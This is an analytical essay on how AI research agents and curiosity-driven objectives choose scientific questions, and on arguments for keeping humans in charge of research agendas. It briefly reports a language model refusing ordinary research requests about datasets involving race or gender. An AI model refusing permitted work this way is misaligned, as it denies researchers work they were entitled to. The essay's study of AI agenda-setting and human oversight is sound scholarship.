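The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the model's belief distributions before and after a test. In the original version, the system earned a reward only if the model's average belief also reached or crossed 0.5. Suppose the model says "true" 24 times out of 30 before a test and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. Its average belief falls from 25 ÷ 32, or 0.78, to 28 ÷ 62, or 0.45, so the system earns a reward. If the model had said "true" 7 times afterwards, its average belief would have been 0.52 and the system would have earned nothing. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues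 replaced this rule with a reward that increases smoothly with the change in average belief, because many hypotheses near the boundary were informative.

They tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, and allowed it 500 hypotheses for each. It found between 5 and 29 percent more surprising results than other search methods. That comparison shows how well the system finds things that surprise the model, which might not surprise anyone else. They therefore also recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific field, and three of them judged each of 1,620 hypotheses. The hypotheses came from searches that used four different rewards:

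| Reward that guided the search | Share that surprised people | Average rating for interest | Average rating for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked whether it was surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked whether the hypothesis was interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked whether it was useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise clearly did best at finding results that surprised people, but there are two reasons for some caution about the 67 percent figure. The participants were recruited through an online service, and their degrees could be in any of several broad fields, so many were not specialists in the subject. The paper also reports 64, 66 and 62 percent for people with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject, and no average of those three could be 67.

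The columns for interest and usefulness matter more for the choice of research questions. People found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. A simpler explanation is that a result can be surprising without being important, so people might not want money spent on investigating it further.

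In a later study, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) point out that AutoDiscovery asked the model for its opinion of each hypothesis without showing it the results of earlier tests. AutoDiscovery could therefore be rewarded several times for the same discovery in different words. When the model was shown the most similar earlier results before giving its opinion, the number of surprises fell by about 37 percent. Human experts agreed that earlier results were relevant to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

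Correcting the reward alone did not help the system find more genuine surprises, so the researchers also changed how it selected hypotheses. They made it skip any hypothesis if earlier results had already changed the model's assessment of it, and prefer those with the lowest average similarity to the 25 closest past hypotheses, which is much like novelty search. Removing near-duplicates also helped. With all these changes, the system found about 31 percent more results that were still surprising given what it had already learned. Two systems with the same objective can therefore investigate quite different things if their designers choose different search procedures.

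Rewarding surprise could also affect which answers the system reports. Suppose it tests 100 false hypotheses that its model rightly rates as unlikely, using a test that wrongly supports a false hypothesis 5 percent of the time. About five will appear true by chance. These results are the surprising ones that earn the reward, and the system will then develop them further. Repeating each surprising test on new data would remove most of these errors, but it would require collecting that data.

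AutoDiscovery's formula has no term for importance, but its designers had to consider importance elsewhere. They selected datasets partly for their "scientific salience", meaning their association with leading publications, so other scientists had already judged the subjects worth studying. They also told the model to think of a "creative and interesting" experiment. AutoDiscovery therefore uses Bayesian surprise to choose only among hypotheses that a language model has already proposed as interesting.

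### Learning taste from citations and ratings

Other researchers have tried to teach machines scientific taste directly. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and they measure a paper's impact by its expected citations:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of citations that paper p receives in its first year, and so on. They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their most accurate version chose correctly for 82.7 percent of pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. It did about as well on papers published after the training period, and training improved its predictions of peer reviewers' scores.

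They then trained a second model to propose research ideas, using a smaller version of the first as the judge. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model about 82 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the research, so this result doesn't show whether the ideas were good.

Tong and colleagues cite David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are a reasonable record of what scientists found useful, but scientists can cite a paper only if they work on something related to it. A study of short bursts of benzene might matter a great deal to the residents of Norco but receive few citations, because hardly anyone has money to study the subject. A machine that learned from citations would propose fewer such studies, leaving even fewer papers on the subject to cite.

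Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and a similar date to make the comparison fairer, since citation habits differ between fields. The model therefore never learned to choose between fields, which is the hardest comparison. It could help the parasitologist compare two malaria projects, but its training gives a funder no basis for using it to choose between malaria research and baldness research.

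*IdeaTaste* (2026) also treats human choices as the standard. It compares the ideas of six language models with those that researchers in four areas of computing later published. The models were closer to the researchers in what they read than in what they proposed, and even a population of ideas 17 times larger did not match the human level. This would be a defect in a machine meant to imitate researchers, but a machine meant to find what researchers had overlooked should differ from them.

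A machine can learn from one person instead of a whole community. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward for each researcher from that researcher's ratings of ideas. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, stored one researcher's preferences in a database that an automated research system could consult when choosing a direction. The system was studying how four-legged robots find their way around obstacles. The team ran it once with the database and once without.

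Both runs refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and the run without the database produced the best trained robot controller. Only the run with the database explored ways to adjust a controller after training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preferences changed the direction of the research but not its score. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be chance. Still, the two runs show how research can meet the same standards of evidence while investigating different things, as defenders of the value-free ideal expect when values influence only the choice of question.

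### Not aimed at anyone's goal, but not neutral in effect

The best case for calling these objectives neutral is that prediction error, learning progress, novelty and Bayesian surprise are defined without reference to profit, health, justice or anyone's reputation. A tobacco company chooses research on asbestos to draw attention away from cigarettes, but a system that seeks compression progress has no such motive. It might also investigate questions that no interest group would fund. Like Weber's anarchist legal scholar, a machine with unusual curiosity might notice problems that everyone else overlooks. Bayesian surprise even rewards testing received opinion, because the reward is largest when a confident belief turns out to be wrong. If nearly every biologist assumed that a trait was an adaptation, evidence that it was a by-product would be especially rewarding.

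This is an advantage, and it supports the view that a choice of question need not rest on moral or social values. A machine that studies parasites because they are hard to predict resembles the wealthy donor who funds malaria research out of fascination. But the machine can detect surprises only in what its designers let it observe. A system that had only the Louisiana regulators' 24-hour air samples would probably never detect the short bursts of benzene, however strongly it was designed to seek surprises. It could investigate them only if somebody had already thought them worth measuring minute by minute.

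The choice of learner can also exclude subjects. Agarwal and colleagues report that the company providing AutoDiscovery's language model sometimes rejected requests about datasets that involved race or gender. They think aggressive safety training was the likely cause. The company may have had good reasons for its rules, but the rules stopped the system from pursuing some questions, and the formula for Bayesian surprise does not show this restriction.

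Bisht and colleagues claim more broadly that AI pushes scientists toward problems they can measure. A learning system needs a measure to optimize and usually a lot of data, so people choose problems that come with both. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, which is to measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as unimportant. For example, a system can search for battery materials that conduct ions well, but people chose conductivity as the goal rather than ease of recycling.

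As evidence, they cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent reduction in the range of topics studied. This narrowing is modest, and it concerns people who used AI as a tool, not machines that followed their own curiosity. It is also hard to tell how much of it AI caused, since scientists in popular fields with plenty of data may have had more use for AI. The claim is more convincing as a point about the objectives themselves. Each objective is a number computed from recorded data, so a subject that nobody has recorded can't earn any reward.

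An objective can therefore favor some people over others even if its formula includes no one's goals. A pollster who dials random landline numbers at midday will mostly reach retired people, even if she isn't trying to. Similarly, a curiosity-driven machine that learns from rich countries' hospital data will mostly make discoveries about those countries' diseases. Lacey's kind of neutrality, in which people with different values can all use what science produces, depends on these effects and not on what the formula includes.

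A designer who noticed this could add records from clinics in malarial regions. The formula would stay the same and would still reward only surprise or progress. But she would have to decide which diseases were missing and how many records of each to add, and she couldn't base those decisions on what would surprise the machine.

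## What sets the agenda of existing AI research agents

People still choose the field in which the best-known AI research agents work, and often much more. A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a study, such as proposing it, running it and writing it up, with little human help. The direction of research in the published systems seems to come mostly from written instructions, the available data and the agent's language model. Designers could instead have an agent select what to study using a formal curiosity objective.

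### What people still decide

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, writes complete machine learning papers. For the first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), people supplied working code for an experiment and the system proposed changes to it. A parasitologist in the same position would receive a finished malaria experiment and could choose only what to change.

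A later version writes its own code. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested it by submitting three of its papers to a workshop attached to a major machine learning conference. They gave the system the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and people picked out the most promising results at each stage. One paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance at the workshop, which accepted 70 percent of submissions. Yamada and colleagues point out that their filtering did not change the papers, since the system would have produced the same three among others at a higher cost. But someone who sees only the selected papers cannot tell what the system usually proposes.

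People make similar decisions in other sciences. According to Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Google's AI co-scientist generates and ranks hypotheses, but scientists set the goals. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran online psychology studies with 288 people. The team, several of whom work for the company behind the system, chose cognitive science because they knew the field and could run its experiments remotely. They also supplied the tests, which measured visual memory, mental rotation of objects and the vividness of mental images. The system formed its own hypotheses within those limits. For example, it tested whether people with precise visual memory are also better at mental rotation, and found no correlation.

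Bisht and colleagues find the same division of labor in some well-known successes. AI systems have proposed a drug for an eye disease and millions of possible crystal structures, but in each case people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

### How Fujimura's agent forms a question

Fujimura separates three decisions: which area to study, which question to ask, and which results to show. In this system a person makes only the first, in one or two sentences. An AI agent chooses the question, and Fujimura reports every run. The agent follows a written procedure:

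1. **List the obvious.** It writes down the first three questions it produces. These can never score more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. **Start from new technology.** It lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later. It then looks for people outside computing who could not make some judgment without them, and writes at least twelve questions.
3. **Check each question.** Does the study need the new technology? Has anyone already applied it to this problem? Does the answer simply follow from definitions? Can public data confirm the AI's judgments? Is the technology available? Would each possible answer change somebody's decision?
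4. **Score.** It searches earlier research on the best five questions, tries out the best three, and scores every question from 1 to 5 on seven axes: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification.
5. **Get criticism.** A different AI model criticizes the best five without seeing their scores.
6. **Choose.** The agent adds up the scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and takes the question with the highest total. If a question scores 2 or less for feasibility, the agent must first narrow it and score it again.

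The agent makes all these judgments itself, and nothing enforces them, but Fujimura decided what it should judge. Suppose a malaria question scores 5 for impact and 2 for novelty, a baldness question scores 2 and 5, and their other scores match. The procedure ranks the questions equally because it gives impact and novelty the same weight. A funder who cared mainly about saving lives would not weight the two criteria equally. The last check in step 3 also favors practical research. A question about how stars form would probably fail it, since nobody's decision depends on the answer.

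### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, changing the instructions along the way, and classified the candidate questions from each run by subject. Most of the later runs used either Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, or GPT-6.1 Sol, made by OpenAI:

| Run | Model | What the instructions said about the area or the readers | On AI behavior or research practice | On societal problems |
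|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; "problems of the AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 6 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; readers are future research agents | 16 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| 7 | Opus 5.5 | Same as run 6 | 15 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same as run 6 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science; readers are people who work in the field | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
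| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same as run 9 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field; a hint about societal problems | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 13 | Opus 5.5 | The same hint; start from new technologies | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

When the instructions named future research agents as the readers, 16 of 19 candidates were about how AI models behave or how research works. The agent chose to study whether results that support a hypothesis make AI agents check their work less. The choice of model may have mattered as much as the wording, because GPT-6.1 Sol had the same sentence about readers in run 8 and wrote only four such candidates out of 15. Fujimura then changed the readers to people in the field, and the number fell from four to zero. The fall could be ordinary variation, because the number rose to three in the next run even though the wording about the area and readers stayed the same.

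The hint about societal problems is much better evidence. In runs 8 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 45 candidates, none of which concerned a societal problem. Fujimura then removed the restriction to computer science and suggested themes such as "discovering societal problems using open data". In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates fitted that description. The topic of the chosen study changed from storing intermediate results in computing to monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

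This shift is hardly surprising, since the agent did roughly what the new sentence suggested, but it shows how little a person needs to write to redirect an agent's whole agenda. However, Fujimura changed other things at the same time and never tested the later system with both the field and the hint left out. The first run had neither, but it also had no procedure for choosing a question. The agent listed two candidates, picked a classic probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed.

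Instructions can also influence the agenda by accident. In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage and similar subjects. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage, and Fujimura suspects the agent took its topics from its working conditions. The next version of the instructions included a rule against this.

The agent studied a different country when the model changed. In run 13, with Opus 5.5, 14 of the 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, and the agent chose to study machine translation of Japan's new names for weather warnings. Both models had instructions in Japanese, but the runs with GPT-6.1 Sol used no Japanese data. Someone who switched models to save money could, without noticing, change whose problems the agent studies.

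Fujimura usually made only one run with each version and changed several parts of the system between versions, so these were not controlled experiments. Fujimura also classified the candidates, and another reader might have sorted some of them differently between "research practice" and "computer systems". That would have little effect on the jump from 0 to 14 societal questions but could affect the smaller differences.

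### The five reported runs

Fujimura then froze the system and reported five runs, all with GPT-6.1 Sol and English instructions. The area was a new technology applied to a societal problem. The agent completed a paper each time, with no human advice about the research:

| What the agent asked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Do corrections to satellite data help detect one-year changes in US tree cover? | Not consistently |
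| How much do forecasts for single places reveal about the chance that several will pass a temperature threshold together? | They leave a wide range of possibilities |
| Does returning to the same locations improve estimates of yearly change in Swiss crop diversity? | It beats visiting new ones, but assuming no change was better still |
| Which training examples and satellite data help a computer map small US wetlands? | Newer data helped in the main test, but not reliably elsewhere |
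| Does the newer satellite data help match wetlands with similar patterns of flooding? | It did not clearly add to what other data showed |

Over the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. Only seven concerned health. It listed the same satellite dataset in every run and used it in four of the five chosen studies, although no run had access to another's results. Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, which requires a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against, conditions that few subjects meet.

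The same conditions would disadvantage the residents of Norco. If nobody has published measurements of short bursts of benzene or their health effects, the agent has nothing to check its conclusions against and must revise or drop the question. The rule makes it harder to publish unsupported claims, but it also steers the agent away from undone science.

The AI critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, which changed how the agent studied its question but never which question it chose. For example, after one objection the agent replaced a computer-classified crop map with farmers' own declarations, because the method had been trained on that map and testing it against the same map would hide shared errors. A second AI model then reran each study. In the last study, it found that control tests with scrambled data had produced effects as large as those from the real data. The draft's summary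 had not taken this into account, and the agent withdrew the claim.

Two other AI models reviewed the finished papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated the papers much higher for correctness than for novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is not settled in advance. No human had yet reviewed the papers. Fujimura decided to count the pilot run after seeing three later results, dropped the last planned run, and disclosed both changes.

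### A record of one researcher's taste

Fujimura changed an agent's instructions, while Zhang and colleagues, in their robot-navigation study, changed whether the system could consult a record of one researcher's preferences. In each of two runs, the system pursued eleven lines of research under the same rules. Both runs were scored on the robot's success rate in crossing a simulated room at six levels of crowding, with extra weight on crowded rooms. At four points in each experiment, the system had to choose a direction, such as what to search for or what to investigate next. In one run it consulted the record at these points, and in the other it relied on the general instructions.

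The system judged its own ideas about as strictly with the record as without it. Even without the record, it counted an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure because it had predicted at least 3. The scores were also close, with the best trained controller reaching about 91 without the record and 88 with it.

The record had more effect on what the system explored. All five experiments on adjusting a controller after training came from the run that had the record. One adjustment, a filter that limits movements toward a collision, raised a controller's score from about 87.5 to 92.4, though Zhang and colleagues chose the filter's setting after seeing the test scores. The record named adjustment after training as one of four areas worth exploring, so its effect was much like that of Fujimura's hint.

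Another difference may have more to do with memory than taste. In the run without the record, the system discovered the same flaw seven times, in separate lines of research: the program teaching the robot never moved sideways. With the record, the system carried a lesson from one line to another within a day.

A different researcher operated each run, so the operators could account for some of these differences. The run without the record also reflected human preferences, because the researchers had already put much of the same taste into the shared rules. For example, the rules gave crowded rooms extra weight and required each prediction to include what would refute it.

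### Whether other models would ask something else

Consulting several models would probably add little variety. Bisht and colleagues had 12 models each propose ten hypotheses to extend each of about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and found that the models' hypotheses converged. They measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. In materials science, hypotheses from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. In biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

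Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a scientist would get from ten answers. Asking ten models instead of one raised the number from 2.9 to only 3.6 in materials science, and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. Some similarity is inevitable when every model starts from the same paper. The study compared the models with one another, so its figures do not show whether ten scientists would have differed more. Its method follows an earlier study known as *Artificial Hivemind*. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-evaluates the evidence for that earlier study's claim that language models give uniform answers.

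### Scientists who use AI tools

The evidence Bisht and colleagues cite for a narrowing of science comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientists who use AI as a tool. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize the use of AI from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published more and received nearly five times as many citations a year as those who did not.

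To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers with similar content lie close together. They took batches of papers and calculated:

range = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of one paper and c is the average position of the batch, so the range is the distance from c to the furthest paper. The median range was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

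Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics scientists study. But they compared two groups of papers, so the figure does not mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63 percent fewer topics. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation, and they found that scientists adopted AI more where data were abundant, which could explain some of the gap. The measure might also exaggerate the gap, since two papers on unrelated diseases could lie closer together just because both abstracts discuss neural networks.

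In most of these papers, AI helped people process data and find patterns, often with methods much older than today's language models. So the study cannot show what an agent would choose to investigate. Fujimura's agent also favored subjects with plenty of data, but its instructions required public data.

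## What follows when an AI system chooses the problem

Fujimura's agent was directed by a sentence or two of instructions, and a curiosity-driven machine is directed by a formula and whatever data its designer supplies. As AI systems become more capable, people may be tempted to let them decide what deserves study simply because of the systems' greater knowledge. There is a general argument that greater knowledge is not a good enough reason, though one of its premises is weaker than it looks.

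### The argument against deferring to a system's knowledge

The argument has four steps:

1. Ranking research questions requires a judgment about what matters.
2. A system that chooses which questions to investigate ranks them.
3. Its choices therefore express some judgment about what matters, which comes from its instructions, its training or its objective.
4. Being accurate about the facts does not by itself make that judgment right.

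Suppose a funder learns that an AI system predicts the results of medical trials better than any doctor. If the argument works, she still needs another reason to let it choose between research on malaria and research on baldness.

The first premise is true only if "what matters" includes what people are curious about, since a donor can fund malaria research because parasites fascinate him. It also has exceptions. One question can come before another because its answer helps answer the other, but that ordering is useful only to someone who has already decided what she wants to understand.

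The second premise is slightly too strong, because a system could draw a question at random or take the first one that looks feasible. But it would still have to treat only some questions as eligible. A lottery that gave a malaria trial the same chance as a count of pebbles would also be hard to defend unless the two were equally important.

The third premise can hold even if an AI system has no opinions about what matters, because its choices can imply weights that nobody considered. In the same way, a funder who keeps choosing studies of adults over equally expensive studies of children acts as if children's lives counted for less, whatever she believes. A more serious problem is that the system's choices may not imply any consistent weights. If it chooses malaria over baldness one day and reverses that choice the next because someone reworded its instructions, it has not expressed a single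 judgment. This complicates the premise, but it gives the funder even less reason to defer to the system.

Bisht and colleagues point out that people now decide which property a system should look for in a battery material by asking which problem is holding back the field and what their laboratories can test. They want future AI scientists to select problems without this help. The judgment about what to study would then come from the system's training, and nobody could find it by reading the system's instructions.

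### Whether a system could know what matters

Weber would have accepted the fourth premise, since he held that science cannot settle a conflict between ultimate ends, but here his view is an assumption. Many philosophers think there are truths about value, for example that a child's death is worse than a man's baldness whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, a system that was accurate about *all* the facts would have to be accurate about these too. The premise avoids this objection only if "the facts" means those that scientists establish by observation and experiment.

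The opposite view of value, that things matter only because people care about them, also causes trouble. On this view, what matters would depend on facts about people, which a system might learn by studying them.

The premise therefore shows only that being good at medicine is not enough evidence that a system knows what matters. It does not show that a capable system could never know this. Researchers can check a prediction about a malaria drug by running a trial, but they cannot run a trial to check whether the system has correctly weighed a child's life against an adult's. The system's record in medicine is still some evidence, since people often disagree about what to study because one of them has the facts wrong. But even a system that knew what mattered might not act on it if its training had rewarded something else, such as citations.

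The argument does not imply that the system's results are unsound, because a trial can be well run whatever the reason for choosing it. Nor does it imply that the system must choose badly, since one that had learned from a wise and generous doctor might choose better than a funder who favors her old university. It also does not imply that people must pick every question. A health minister already lets a research council choose which studies to fund, but she can ask its members for their reasons and replace them if she finds the reasons poor.

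### Heidari and Mohseni's case for human direction

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people should keep the choice of research questions even if AI does the rest of science better than they do. They deliberately assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers, and someone would still have to decide what to ask it.

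In their view, one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding, which a community shares and pursues for human ends. From this they derive a test with two requirements for delegating a research task to AI:

- **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people must keep the judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

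One proposal divides authority over research between two groups. Public institutions and the communities that research affects would have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, and researchers over its hypotheses, methods and interpretation. Patients and health services would have a say in whether to study malaria or baldness, while a parasitologist would decide which explanation of immunity to test.

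The two requirements rest on different reasons. Heidari and Mohseni think understanding is valuable in itself and lets people notice and correct mistakes. They defend human direction mainly by arguing that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue. Someone who thought science aims at knowledge, whether or not any human understands it, could reject the first requirement and keep the second.

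Their proposal lets AI suggest questions and hypotheses, search the literature for a systematic review, look for errors and repeat published studies. But a named researcher must take responsibility for each question that a team pursues, endorse it for reasons she can state, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. In an emergency, the people affected or their representatives may decide democratically to let AI do the research before anyone understands it, but people must still direct it.

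Heidari and Mohseni reserve direction for humans, but not permanently. They point out that current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that scientists cannot sanction them as they sanction one another. If future systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide how to share direction with them.

### The election analogy

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values could choose research questions for us. They reply that even if an AI could forecast elections perfectly, citizens would still need to vote, because a winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting, not from a correct forecast. Following Kitcher, they hold that the people affected by research likewise settle what is significant by deliberating about it.

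The analogy is most convincing when deliberation would change what people want. A resident of Norco who has never heard of benzene doesn't want research on it until a neighbor explains what the refinery releases. A system that recorded only her present preferences would miss that change. A better system might predict what she would want after a year of public meetings, but if the prediction replaced the meetings, she would not learn what they would have taught her.

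The analogy is less convincing for small decisions. An election gives a few people power over everyone else, so those who voted for the loser need a reason to accept the result. A grant for baldness research gives nobody that kind of power. The case for public deliberation is much stronger for a national research budget than for one laboratory's next experiment. Heidari and Mohseni accept something like this, since they would reserve full deliberation for important decisions and let people delegate many routine ones.

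### Whether present agendas are any better

A critic can reply that hardly anyone votes on research agendas now. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) discusses a large example, the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. The mission is meant to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents across the national laboratories. Jeannot argues that its priorities come from national security and competition with China, not from the scientific community. This only partly supports the critic. Heidari and Mohseni want public institutions to set priorities, so they need not object just because scientists did not set these. Their objection would have to be that the public had too little say in the decision.

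They reply to the critic that people should make deliberation more inclusive rather than replace it. That is a good answer if more inclusive deliberation is available. But often the choice will be between a closed committee and a system that has surveyed thousands of people. If the system put research on short bursts of benzene on the agenda and the committee never had, the residents of Norco would have more influence through the system.

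Heidari and Mohseni welcome systems that aggregate people's preferences and propose agendas, so they disagree with this critic mostly about who should have the final say. Their position is stronger than it may seem, because somebody has to decide whom to survey and how to count the answers, and the system cannot get those decisions from the survey itself. Suppose 900 taxpayers would slightly prefer research on baldness and 100 desperately want research on malaria. If each person has one vote, baldness wins by 900 to 100. If the system also counts how strongly people feel, scoring each of the 900 as 1 and each of the 100 as 20, malaria wins by 2,000 to 900. Children in other countries, who are the most likely to die of malaria, may not be surveyed at all.

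Keeping the final say with people has drawbacks, which Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. People can be slow and biased, and narrow interests can gain control over them. A board that rejects a better proposal may delay a treatment that would have saved lives. Heidari and Mohseni ask only that people make such decisions openly, so that others can challenge them. Openness makes mistakes easier to correct but does not prevent them.

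### Four ways to divide the choice

People and AI systems can share agenda choice in several ways, and the judgment about what matters enters at a different point in each:

| Arrangement | In malaria research | Where the judgment about what matters enters |
|---|---|---|
| People fix the ranking | A ministry lists ten questions in order, and the system investigates them | In the ministry's list |
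| People state an aim, and the system turns it into questions | The ministry asks for research that will reduce the harm malaria does | In the aim, and in how the system interprets it |
| The system proposes a shortlist, and people approve | The system offers five projects, and a board picks one | In whatever produced the shortlist, then in the board's choice |
| The system chooses and reports | The system runs studies and publishes them | In its instructions, training and objective |

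People have the most control when they rank the research questions, but they can rank only the questions they have thought of. A system that had read the whole literature might identify a better question.

Stating an aim avoids this problem but leaves the system to interpret the aim. Suppose one line of research would probably lead to better mosquito nets and save 20,000 lives over the next five years, while another might lead to a vaccine and save 100,000 lives, but not for fifteen years. A system told to "reduce the harm malaria does" would still have to work out how to weigh lives saved sooner against lives saved later, or deaths against missed school. The same difficulty arises in Parker's epistemic projection, but there scientists and the people who will use the research write the brief together and can ask each other what they meant. An AI system could also ask what was meant, if its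 designer required it to.

If the system chooses a question and reports its choice afterward, people can change its instructions for next time, but they cannot get the money back. This may be acceptable for hundreds of short analyses of existing data, where a poor choice wastes an hour of computing. It is much harder to accept for a five-year trial. The system's report would also be more useful if it listed the questions the system rejected, since the finished studies show only the ones it chose.

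Scientists already combine these arrangements. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but they usually supplied specific questions themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate them. This is nearly the reverse of stating an aim and letting the system fill in the details. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. The scientists had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, so others may use AI differently. Still, the result suggests that a system can influence a scientist's broad direction even if she writes every research question herself.

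### Shortlists and the people who approve them

A board that makes the final choice from an AI system's shortlist can approve only the questions on it. Suppose the system considers 200 questions and shows the board the five it expects to attract the most citations. The question the board would have valued most might be fortieth on the system's list. The board can reject all five, but it has no way of knowing that the system considered a better one.

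The board could ask for five more questions, drawn at random from the other 195, to see whether the shortlist had left out a whole topic. If 39 of the 195 concerned pollution, there would be about a 68 percent chance that at least one of them appeared, and the board could ask why none had reached the shortlist. The draw would be much less useful for finding one particular question the board wanted, which would have only about a 2.6 percent chance of appearing. Board members could also write down their own questions before looking at the system's. Heidari and Mohseni recommend a similar precaution for interpreting results, because seeing an AI's reading first can anchor the researcher's own.

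People may also approve proposals without much thought. Heidari and Mohseni require a named researcher because nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI had ranked first. Others can hold a named researcher responsible, and asking for her reasons should discourage careless approval. But the system can also supply the reasons, and she may find them persuasive because they are good or because she has not thought of any others.

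Their own paper shows how hard it can be to say who chose what. Heidari discloses that Claude recommended building the framework on a single principle and that she decided to do so. Claude also suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. None of this is improper, and she wrote the thesis and the first draft without AI. By the paper's own standard, the framework is hers because she can defend it and could have rejected the suggestions. That is a reasonable standard of responsibility, but we still don't know what she would have written if Claude had suggested something else.

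### Small choices inside a large project

A person who freely chooses the question may still leave much of the agenda to the system. Suppose the parasitologist asks it to find out why some children never become seriously ill with malaria. It has to decide which villages to include, whether to count fevers or hospital visits, which explanation to test first, and whether to spend another month on an odd result. If it leaves out villages without clinic records because their data are incomplete, it may study only the better-off children, even though the parasitologist never chose to limit the study to them.

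She cannot approve every such choice without losing most of the benefit of delegating. Heidari and Mohseni would let the system make routine choices while people keep the standards and the authority to overrule it. They also acknowledge that a choice of method can carry a value judgment. But someone must decide which choices are routine, and if the system decides when to consult her, it is already judging what matters. She could instead list in advance the changes that always need her approval, such as changes to who is studied or which outcome counts. The list would not cover everything, but it would have caught the missing villages.

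People currently have many chances to notice such things, because AI agents still need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful AI research tasks of four to eight hours done by the company's agents involved at least one human intervention. The figure does not show whether people stepped in to correct a judgment about what mattered or just to fix a bug. As agents improve, people will have fewer reasons to look at work in progress.

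### What the laboratories say

The same post, dated 6 September 2026, states that "People still set our research priorities" and that people judge which ideas to pursue. As partial evidence, OpenAI classified the text that its coding agents produced and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share is a poor measure of the agents' influence, because a decision can take very few words, just as one hint about societal problems was enough to redirect Fujimura's agent.

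On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist described one such priority in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to two things it considers more urgent: automating research on how to make AI act as people intend, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors. His reasoning combines a forecast of how fast AI will improve, which events could prove wrong, with a judgment about which dangers and benefits matter most.

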